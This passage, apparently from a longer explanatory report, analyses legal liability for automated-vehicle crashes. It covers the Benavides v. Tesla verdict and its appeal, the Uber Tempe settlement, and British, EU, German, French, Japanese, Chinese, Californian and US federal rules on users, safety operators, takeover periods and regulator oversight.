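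Causation was the weak point in the plaintiffs' case. Cummings conceded that McGee might have used his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers run that stop sign while driving manually. But the road had curves and drop-offs, which would have made it harder for him to search for a dropped phone without Autopilot.

McGee's testimony helped both sides. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but he also thought of the system as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Judge Beth Bloom compared him to a captain who is responsible for the voyage but expects the copilot to step in. She rejected Tesla's argument that it had no duty to warn of an obvious danger. She reasoned that although everyone knows distracted driving is dangerous, the danger of relying on Autopilot to prevent a crash may be less obvious.

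Tesla warned of that danger at length in the manual, but McGee had not read it, which would normally defeat a claim over inadequate warnings. Bloom nevertheless let a jury decide whether the manual, which owners had to find on the car's touchscreen, was too hard to reach. The dashboard messages told drivers what to do but did not mention death or injury, so she considered them closer to instructions than warnings.

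The evidence that the name "Autopilot" misled people was weaker. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. That is a small minority under a test based on the ordinary consumer, though in a large fleet it could mean thousands of mistaken drivers.

Bloom dismissed two other claims before trial. The manufacturing defect claim failed because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. The victims also could not bring a separate claim over Tesla's misleading statements, because they had not relied on those statements themselves.

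### How one third of the fault became $243 million

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, it valued the loss to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's injuries at $70 million. The award against Tesla follows in three steps:

- total compensatory damages = $59 million + $70 million = $129 million
- Tesla's share = 33% of $129 million = $42.57 million
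- total against Tesla = $42.57 million + $200 million in punitive damages = $242.57 million

Less than a fifth of the award therefore depended on how the jury divided fault. That division did not reduce the punitive damages, because those punish Tesla for its own conduct.

McGee's share was $86.43 million. He had settled with the victims before the trial for an undisclosed sum, and Tesla did not have to make up any shortfall. If he had been driving for work as a Tesla employee, vicarious liability would have made the company responsible for the whole $129 million. In this respect, someone hit by a company's test vehicle is better protected than someone hit by a customer's car.

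The jury could award punitive damages only if there was clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For carmakers, Florida's courts describe the standard as a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Bloom had allowed the claim because safety investigators had urged carmakers to restrict such systems to suitable roads, and Tesla had not done so, although it could have.

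In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone and said that evidence about Elon Musk's predictions, other crashes and missing data had inflamed the jury. It also noted that Angulo's $70 million exceeded the $54 million his side had requested. Bloom denied the motion in February 2026, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

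Tesla is probably more likely to reduce the punitive damages than to overturn the finding of fault. In February 2025 a Florida appeal court refused to allow punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, over another fatal Autopilot crash, because the features were "state-of-the-art" and met industry standards. Federal judges applying Florida law normally follow such rulings. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it came at an earlier stage, with less evidence of what Tesla knew and what other makers could already do. The Eleventh Circuit may find that difference too small to justify a different result.

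Even if the jury could award punitive damages, the amount is in dispute. Florida generally caps them at three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which allows $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla and the Chamber would apply it only to Tesla's share, and argue that the US Constitution sets an even lower limit.

| Possible result | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
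|---|---|---|---|
| The jury's award stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |

The Chamber gives the example of a defendant who is 1% at fault for a $1 million injury. The defendant's share is $10,000, but a cap based on the full loss would allow $3 million in punitive damages. This is a fair objection in extreme cases. But a cap based on the defendant's share is odd too, because it reduces a maker's punishment whenever the driver behaves worse, even though the maker's own conduct is the same.

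### Why other claimants lost or settled

*Benavides* produced the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash. Most people who die in such crashes are the drivers themselves, and Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that a driver with 67% of the fault would have received no compensation in most states. A bystander has no share of the fault that would reduce the award, and never agreed to supervise the car.

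Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. The jury found Tesla blameless. Tesla settled another case on the eve of trial. Fortune (2025) reports that judges dismissed or Tesla settled many similar cases, and that Tesla turned down an offer to settle *Benavides* for $60 million, a quarter of the verdict.

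The results fit the idea that bystanders have stronger claims than drivers, but one verdict can't establish it. Companies have good reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the cases that reach a jury may be a poor sample of the claims people bring.

### Evidence that never reaches a courtroom

Uber reached its first settlement with Elaine Herzberg's family, covering her husband and daughter, less than two weeks after the crash, for an undisclosed sum. The agreement spared them a dispute over how far she was at fault for crossing where she did. By comparison, the victims in *Benavides* waited more than six years for a verdict, and Tesla was still appealing a year later.

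Because Uber settled so early, its executives did not have to answer the family's lawyers under oath about the second operator or the disabled automatic braking, and no judge ordered the company to hand over its emails. Florida has a law against agreements that conceal a public hazard, but such a law has little effect when a case ends before anyone has gathered the evidence. The NTSB made much of the missing information public when it published its investigation of the Tempe crash in 2019, but the public might learn very little about a crash that no federal agency investigates.

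The NTSB's conclusions would not have helped the family much in court either, because federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) summarises a ruling in which Bloom applied the bar to reports about other crashes as well, including their factual sections. She admitted 211 crash reports from NHTSA, but only to show that Tesla knew of a possible danger. The bar covers the Board's own reports, but lawyers can generally still use the separate factual reports by its investigators. Herzberg's family could therefore have relied on the measurements of the operator's gaze, but not on the finding about Uber's safety culture.

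A lawsuit can also uncover evidence that a company says it does not have. In *Benavides*, an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers did not exist. Electrek reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. According to Tesla's motion, she had found no bad faith in how the company handled the data before the trial began. If the victims had settled early, they would have had little reason to pay someone to look for the data.

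### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain has tried to separate compensation for victims from disputes over fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove negligence or a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If the victim was partly at fault, the insurer can reduce the payment.

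This would suit the injured pedestrian. She would not need an expert on software, and an insurer with thousands of policies is better placed than she is to bring a claim against a carmaker. But the insurer may decide that a small claim isn't worth pursuing, and then the maker pays nothing for a bad design.

The rule mostly excludes people hurt when a supervisor stops watching, because it applies only to vehicles that the government has approved as able to drive themselves safely, and only while nobody needs to monitor them. A pedestrian hit by a Level 2 car, or by a test vehicle that depends on its safety operator, still has to prove that someone was negligent. If she succeeds, compulsory insurance means that she will probably be paid.

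### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive treats software as a product and holds a maker responsible for defects that arise from later updates that the maker controls. Claimants do not have to prove negligence, but they must still show a defect, damage and a causal link.

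The directive makes that proof easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or causal link is likely. A pedestrian who could not explain why a neural network did not respond to her might benefit from both rules.

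The directive requires courts to consider reasonably foreseeable use, so the argument about predictable inattention applies in Europe too. It also prevents a maker from reducing what it owes the victim because a third party contributed to the harm. On the *Benavides* findings, a maker would owe the full compensatory damages and have to recover the driver's share from the driver. The total would still be far lower than in Florida, because the directive provides no punitive damages and European courts award much less for pain and suffering.

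Under the EU's product liability directive, manufacturers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may limit it. This defence would be hard to use for inattention under automation, because psychologists have published experiments on the problem since 1993. The directive may also cover test vehicles, unlike most American product liability law, because it applies to products that a business puts into service without selling them.

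### A computer driver with a human driver's duties

To simplify compensation claims, the law professor William Widen and the safety engineer Phil Koopman propose that the law treat an automated driving system as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a competent human driver. If the computer drove in a way that would be negligent in a person, the manufacturer would pay.

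The injured pedestrian could then make an ordinary traffic claim. In the Tempe crash, a human driver who had Herzberg in view for more than five seconds without braking would plainly have been negligent. Her family would not have needed to prove why the software kept reclassifying her, or that a better design was available. Jurors understand driving much better than object classification, and a trial would cost less.

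Carmakers can object that the standard ignores overall safety. A system might prevent a hundred crashes that humans would cause, and its maker would still have to pay for one strange mistake that no human would make. Widen and Koopman can answer that human drivers get no credit for years of careful driving either. A maker whose cars crash less should also have fewer claims to pay.

Another objection is that a human standard may be too low. Lidar can detect a person in the dark whom no driver could see, and a computer should arguably be required to use that ability. Courts could treat the human standard as a minimum and leave product liability in place for systems that should perform better.

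Fault is harder to assign when control is shared. If a computer driver and a human supervisor both fail to notice a pedestrian and the car hits her, each has breached a duty to her, and a jury has to divide the fault between them. The experiments on blame described earlier suggest that jurors may assign too much of it to the human. Widen and Koopman would limit this by protecting a person from blame for a period after the car asks them to take over. This would help a Level 3 user more than a Level 2 driver or a safety operator, so courts would still have to decide how much inattention the manufacturer should have expected.

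## How statutes and regulators assign responsibility in advance

Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, a jury would still have to decide after each crash how closely the supervisor should have been watching. Some legislatures have tried to settle that question beforehand. Suppose a driver switches on an approved Level 3 system and reads a message on the car's screen. The car never prompts her to take over, fails to respond to a pedestrian and kills him.

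| Place | What the user had to do | Who could face criminal charges | What the company had to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, once its 2024 Act is fully in force | Be ready to answer a takeover request | The company, for hiding safety information or for corporate manslaughter | Safety information that regulations or official notices demand |
| Germany | Stay alert enough to take over without delay | The user, if other signs made the danger obvious; individual staff, if negligent | A record of whether the user or the system had control |
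| France | Be able to answer a takeover request | The manufacturer, if it was at fault | The same kind of record, for police |
| Japan | Be able to take over at once | The user or individual staff, if negligent | A record of how the system was operating |
| Shenzhen, China | Watch the car and its surroundings | The user, if negligent | At least 90 seconds of data from before the crash |
| California | Be ready to take over as the system requires | The user, if negligent | Crashes, mileage and system failures |

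Reading the message would be lawful in Britain or France but a breach of duty in Shenzhen, even in the same car at the same level of automation.

### Britain: immunity for users, disclosure duties for companies

The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart designed the British scheme around three new legal roles. A "user-in-charge" sits where they could drive but lets the vehicle drive itself. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer, is responsible for keeping the vehicle safe. A licensed operator oversees journeys with no user-in-charge.

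Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". The user-in-charge then commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. A user-in-charge who was reading a message when the vehicle, driving itself, killed a pedestrian would therefore be safe from prosecution over the death.

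She would lose her immunity if she ignored a takeover request until the time allowed had run out, or if she had tampered with the car so that the system worked where it was not authorised. The immunity does not cover her own condition, so she could still be prosecuted for being drunk. If she took the wheel half a second before the impact, she would remain immune unless her driving after that moment was careless and contributed to the death.

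The user must also prove that she was the user-in-charge and that no request had expired. Her defence therefore depends heavily on the car's records, which the company is likely to hold.

The Act's new offences concern information. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or withholds information it has to provide, unless it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence for an individual is five years in prison, or 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. The Act creates no offence of causing a death through faulty software, but the government can fine the self-driving entity or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation, and prosecutors can still use the general law on corporate manslaughter.

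Companies may also have to nominate a person who answers for the information they supply. If the company commits an offence relating to that information, the nominated person is also guilty unless they prove due diligence, and a senior manager is guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it. These rules avoid much of the difficulty of finding out who knew what.

Cruise's false report to NHTSA would fit the basic offence well. The 14-year offence would not apply to the woman whom the Cruise car dragged, because the company filed its report after she was hurt. It could apply if another car later dragged someone in the same way. These duties might not have bound Uber in 2018, because they fall on self-driving entities and licensed operators, and a company testing cars with a safety operator need not be either.

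Most of the scheme is not yet in force. The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The transport minister Lightwood (2026) said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the statement would go before Parliament in 2027. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* puts full implementation in the second half of that year. Until then, no user-in-charge in Britain has the new immunity.

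Two parts of the UK's self-driving regime have moved faster than the rest. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that permits for automated passenger services became available on 15 May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a car that has not been officially approved as able to drive itself. This rule addresses overtrust more directly than drowsiness or distraction. The evidence that product names mislead many drivers is modest, but the rule does not make driving less safe.

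### Germany, France and Japan

Germany has allowed Level 3 drivers to look away since 2017 but still treats them as drivers. Its Road Traffic Act, as reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1*, requires them to remain receptive enough to take over without delay when the system prompts them or when obvious circumstances show that it is operating outside its intended conditions.

The second duty could matter in the pedestrian case. If the car had been weaving for a minute while other drivers honked, a prosecutor could argue that the user should have taken over without waiting for a request. If the ride had been smooth, she would have a good defence. Negligent homicide in Germany doesn't require a gross deviation from ordinary care, so the scope of her duty matters more than it would in Arizona. German criminal law punishes only individuals, although a company may have to pay a regulatory fine.

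For Level 4 vehicles, a 2021 law created the "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre. A 2026 paper by the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, describes the role as a new subject of liability. The supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously but must respond when the vehicle reports a problem. If the vehicle failed to detect the pedestrian and reported nothing, a supervisor who was looking away would probably not have breached any duty. The vehicle's keeper must ensure that someone performs the role and must give operating data to the federal vehicle authority on request.

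France has gone furthest in moving criminal responsibility to the manufacturer. Under an ordinance of April 2021, in force since September 2022, the driver is not criminally responsible for what the car does while an approved system is driving within its conditions of use. If the car kills or injures someone during that time, the manufacturer can be guilty of involuntary homicide or injury, but only if it was at fault. This avoids a gap in the British scheme, where there may be nobody to prosecute if the software is bad. But prosecutors must still prove that the engineering or testing fell short, which was the hard part of the Tempe case.

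Japan legalised Level 3 cars in 2020 and still treats the user as the driver. The user may look at a screen if they can take over at once, but can still be charged with negligent driving. Since April 2023, companies have been able to run Level 4 services with a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission. Each company must appoint a trained supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely. The supervisor must stop the service if the monitoring equipment fails, and after a crash must alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene. These duties are specific enough for a court to check, but they mostly concern what happens after a fault has appeared. They would be little help in deciding who is to blame when a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian.

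### China and California

China has relied mainly on national pilot schemes and city rules for systems above Level 2. Shenzhen's regulations, in force since August 2022, are among the most detailed. They require a Level 3 user to stay in the driver's seat, monitor the car and its surroundings, and be ready to take over. This is nearly the same duty a Level 2 driver has, which removes most of the attraction of Level 3. If the car breaks a traffic law, police penalise the driver or, if there is none, the car's owner or manager. If a defect caused a crash, whoever pays compensation can seek reimbursement from the manufacturer.

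Assigning responsibility to the user in advance makes it simple for police to find the responsible person. But it also imposes a duty on the user to keep watch for long periods, which Bainbridge thought nobody could do effectively. The user could be blamed for a lapse that the manufacturer's product encourages.

California's vehicle code treats the person in the driver's seat of an autonomous vehicle as its operator, and gives a Level 3 user no immunity comparable to Britain's. Prosecutors can charge misdemeanour vehicular manslaughter on ordinary negligence alone. A user who looked away because the state had approved a system that allowed her to do so would have a strong argument that she was not negligent, but her defence would depend on a court accepting it.

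California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations for companies on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a developer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each stage requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and a safety case covering hardware, software and operations. Developers must also report mileage, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that become stuck, and must train their remote workers to a state standard. Robotaxi companies need separate permission from the Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

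Police can now issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Koopman said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that even a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but that keeping count of violations might still motivate it. The count is only useful if the DMV acts on it.

The department's stronger power is to restrict where, when and how fast a company's vehicles drive. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting on 11 November 2026, after three of the company's cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101. Nobody was hurt. Waymo could continue on ordinary streets, and it chose to limit its freeway driving in other states. A restriction like this constrains the people who decide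 where the cars go, and the department can impose it before anyone dies and without proving a crime.

### When a safety operator is still the driver

Most of these protections do not apply if the vehicle in the example is a prototype and the person looking away is a paid safety operator. Under the British definition, a vehicle does not travel "autonomously" if someone is watching it and ready to intervene immediately, which is what a safety operator does. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also gives immunity only in authorised vehicles, so an operator testing a prototype has none.

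Britain's *Code of Practice* (2023) for trials makes the operator responsible for safe operation in both manual and automated modes. Operators must be ready to act even if the system issues no takeover request, and the usual ban on watching unrelated screens still applies. The Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) records an update in June 2026 to simplify and clarify the requirements for safety drivers.

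If the Tempe crash had happened in London, prosecutors could have charged the operator with causing death by careless driving. They would have had to prove that her driving fell below the standard of a competent and careful driver, which is easier than proving a gross deviation. The maximum sentence is five years. The more serious offence of causing death by dangerous driving requires driving far below that standard and carries up to life imprisonment.

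On paper, the 2023 code sets stricter standards for companies than Arizona did. It calls for a safety case, limits on fatigue and a way of measuring operators' attention, and it recommends considering a second operator. But a company does not need a permit for an ordinary trial, and breaking the code is not itself an offence, though a court may take the breach into account. Uber could have started testing under the code with the same weaknesses, and the code would mainly have mattered in legal proceedings afterwards.

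The public may not notice whether a service is legally driverless. Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that they used the ordinary licensing route for private hire cars. A licensed driver must therefore sit at the wheel, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible while the software drives. At that time, no operator had completed the first stage of London's process for the new permits. A separate national pilot scheme covers vehicles with no safety driver, according to *Interacting with self-driving vehicles*, government guidance for the emergency services.

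Germany also requires constant supervision during tests, by a driver or by a technical supervisor on site. Since 2019, by contrast, French law has protected a test driver from criminal responsibility while the system is driving as its permit allows and is signalling to the driver that it can handle the traffic. The permit holder is then responsible if it was at fault. Under French law, the Tempe prosecution would have had to start with the test permit and its requirements for the operator, which would have brought the company's choices into the case immediately.

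### How long a user has to take over

Laws that let people stop watching the road have to define when they must pay attention again. UN Regulation No. 157 normally gives the user ten seconds to take back control, during which a car at 70 mph travels more than 1,000 feet. The car may start its emergency stop immediately if it has a severe failure, and it must try to avoid an imminent collision without waiting for the user.

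Under the British Act, the requirements for each vehicle must give the user long enough to prepare and take control when the car requests it, but the Act does not set a number of seconds. People with disabilities must be able to perceive the request. The car must keep driving safely during the handover period, signal when it ends, and deal safely with a user who does nothing.

Suppose a car in Britain gives its user ten seconds to take over after a request. If it hits a pedestrian at six seconds, she is immune even if she has not looked up. If it hits and kills someone at 12 seconds and she has not responded, she can be prosecuted as a driver. But her immunity returns if the death resulted from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response, for example by driving on instead of stopping. She only has to produce enough evidence to raise that point, and prosecutors must then disprove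 it beyond reasonable doubt. A user who falls asleep is therefore not automatically to blame for everything the car does next. The French ordinance also makes the driver responsible again if they have not taken over when the transition period ends.

German law requires the system to leave the driver "sufficient" time to take over, and the driver to act without delay, meaning without culpable hesitation. A driver who takes eight seconds to respond may have complied if she needed them to understand a confusing junction, but not if she spent them finishing a message. Germany's consumer federation, vzbv, objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the bill did not define a timely request. The objection is fair from a driver's point of view, because she can't know in advance how much time a court will consider enough.

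A fixed takeover period is easier to prove from the car's data but may be too short for a drowsy Level 3 user. A flexible standard can allow for drowsiness but leaves more to argue about in court. Neither helps if the system never detects the pedestrian or, as in Tempe, sounds its alert too late.

### Arizona and federal regulators

In the United States, NHTSA regulates vehicles, while states license drivers and set the rules of the road. An automated driving system is vehicle equipment that does a driver's job, so each level of government can leave the hard questions to the other. NHTSA sets standards, investigates defects and can order recalls, but it does not approve cars before they go on sale.

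Arizona chose to attract developers. Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies in 2015 to support testing, and the state required little beyond a licensed driver, insurance and registration. In December 2016 California's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved cars to Arizona, where Ducey welcomed them with "open arms and wide open roads". He suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death.

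The NTSB named the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor in the crash. It recommended that the state require each developer to submit an application with a plan for preventing crashes and managing inattentive operators, and that experts evaluate the application before the state grants a permit. The statute Arizona passed in 2021 includes neither requirement. Companies running vehicles with no human driver must submit written assurances and a plan for dealing with the police, but companies can test vehicles with a licensed human driver without such a review.

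An application might not have prevented the Tempe crash, because Uber's written rules looked adequate. The expert panel was the more valuable part of the recommendation, because experts could have asked whether managers enforced the rules. California's permit system at the time did not require two operators either, so its contrast with Arizona is weaker evidence than it appears, though California could revoke a company's permit.

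The NTSB also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing agencies, to encourage other states to adopt the same review. The association's guidelines advise states to require testing permits, but the guidelines are not binding.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before testing, and that it evaluate whether each plan had adequate safeguards, including monitoring of the operator. NHTSA had made such assessments voluntary in 2017. Its responses have been narrower than the NTSB wanted. In 2020 it launched a voluntary website for sharing information about tests, from 2021 it required crash reports, and in January 2025 it proposed a voluntary assessment programme. None of these requires a developer to show anyone, before testing starts, its plan for keeping operators attentive.

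Much of the evidence on Tesla's robotaxis comes from crash reports, but these omit inattentive operators who avoid a crash by luck.

Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the federal Department of Transportation urged developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances. California's new rules require companies to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message.

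The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, as introduced in Congress in February, would require a safety case for automated driving systems. It would also raise the number of vehicles each manufacturer can exempt from federal standards from 2,500 to 90,000 a year, and limit the states' power to set their own rules. The safety case would partly meet the NTSB's request. Limiting state law risks slowing regulation, because California restricted Waymo quickly, whereas NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's systems for years.

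### Whether anyone can sue a regulator

A company whose poor oversight contributes to a death may have to pay damages, but a government usually does not. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims against US agencies but excludes those based on decisions that involve policy judgement. NHTSA's choice to keep self-assessments voluntary is almost certainly such a decision.

Courts are more willing to hear a claim when officials break a definite rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a child caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that a federal agency had licensed it without receiving legally required test data. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed because the agency had no discretion to skip that step.

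Arizona's statute follows a similar pattern. The state has absolute immunity for fundamental policy decisions, but a weaker immunity, which gross negligence can defeat, for granting or failing to revoke a permit. A state that never sets up a permit system is therefore safer from lawsuits than one that sets it up and runs it badly. Arizona's light regulation in 2018 may have both helped to cause the crash and protected the state from paying for it. A claimant seeking damages also could not have used the NTSB's finding against the transport department as evidence, because the bar on the Board's reports applies regardless of the defendant.

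Herzberg's relatives filed a $10 million claim against the city of Tempe in 2019. It was a fairly ordinary complaint about road design, concerning a paved path across the median that seemed to invite people to cross there.

People can also sue to overturn a rule instead of seeking money. CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* reports that the union challenged the regulations that let companies apply to run heavy trucks without drivers. A court that agreed with the union could block the rules, but doing so would not compensate anyone for a crash. The usual sanction for past failures of oversight is criticism from bodies such as the NTSB or from voters.

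### Laws that require a human aboard

Before the Teamsters sued, California's legislature had passed union-backed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human safety operator in every automated vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed both, arguing of the first that existing law already gave regulators enough authority. The DMV's April 2026 rules then allowed such trucks on public roads, though companies must begin with a safety driver.

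Supporters argue that a person aboard can catch mistakes that the software does not recognise. A remote assistant who waits for requests cannot do this. Someone in the cab can also put out warning triangles, speak to the police or move the truck manually if the system fails. The rule would also protect jobs, which is a legitimate aim, but a bill can do that without doing much for safety.

Opponents of requiring a human operator can cite the evidence on automation complacency and argue that the operator may be there mainly to take the blame. An operator also costs 50 cents per mile, assuming a wage of $25 an hour and an average speed of 50 mph.

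| Without a human, the truck would crash seriously once every | The operator prevents | Miles for each crash prevented | Wages for each crash prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | Half | 20,000 | $10,000 |
| 1,000,000 miles | Half | 2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The crash rates and the operator's success rate are invented. An operator is plainly worth paying for in the first row, which resembles an early prototype. In the second row, whether one is worth paying for depends on how bad the crashes are. US transport officials value the prevention of one death at more than $13 million, so spending $1 million to prevent each crash would be worthwhile if more than about one in 13 of those crashes would have killed someone. That is plausible for a heavy truck at motorway speed. But complacency would probably be worse in this second case, and if the operator prevented only one crash in ten,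 the cost would rise to $5 million per crash prevented.

A law should therefore state what the human is there to do. In 2025 Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat of its trucks in Texas at the truck manufacturer's request, while saying that the system still did all the driving. That arrangement could satisfy a rule that only required someone to be aboard, even if nobody had a duty to watch the road. If the operator must watch, the same law needs to cover breaks, monitoring and shift length, or it will create thousands of jobs like the one in Tempe. California takes a staged approach, requiring a safety driver until the developer has the mileage and the safety case to go without one. But the 500,000 miles it requires are too few to measure a death rate. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so a truck could pass that test and still be far more dangerous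 than a human driver.
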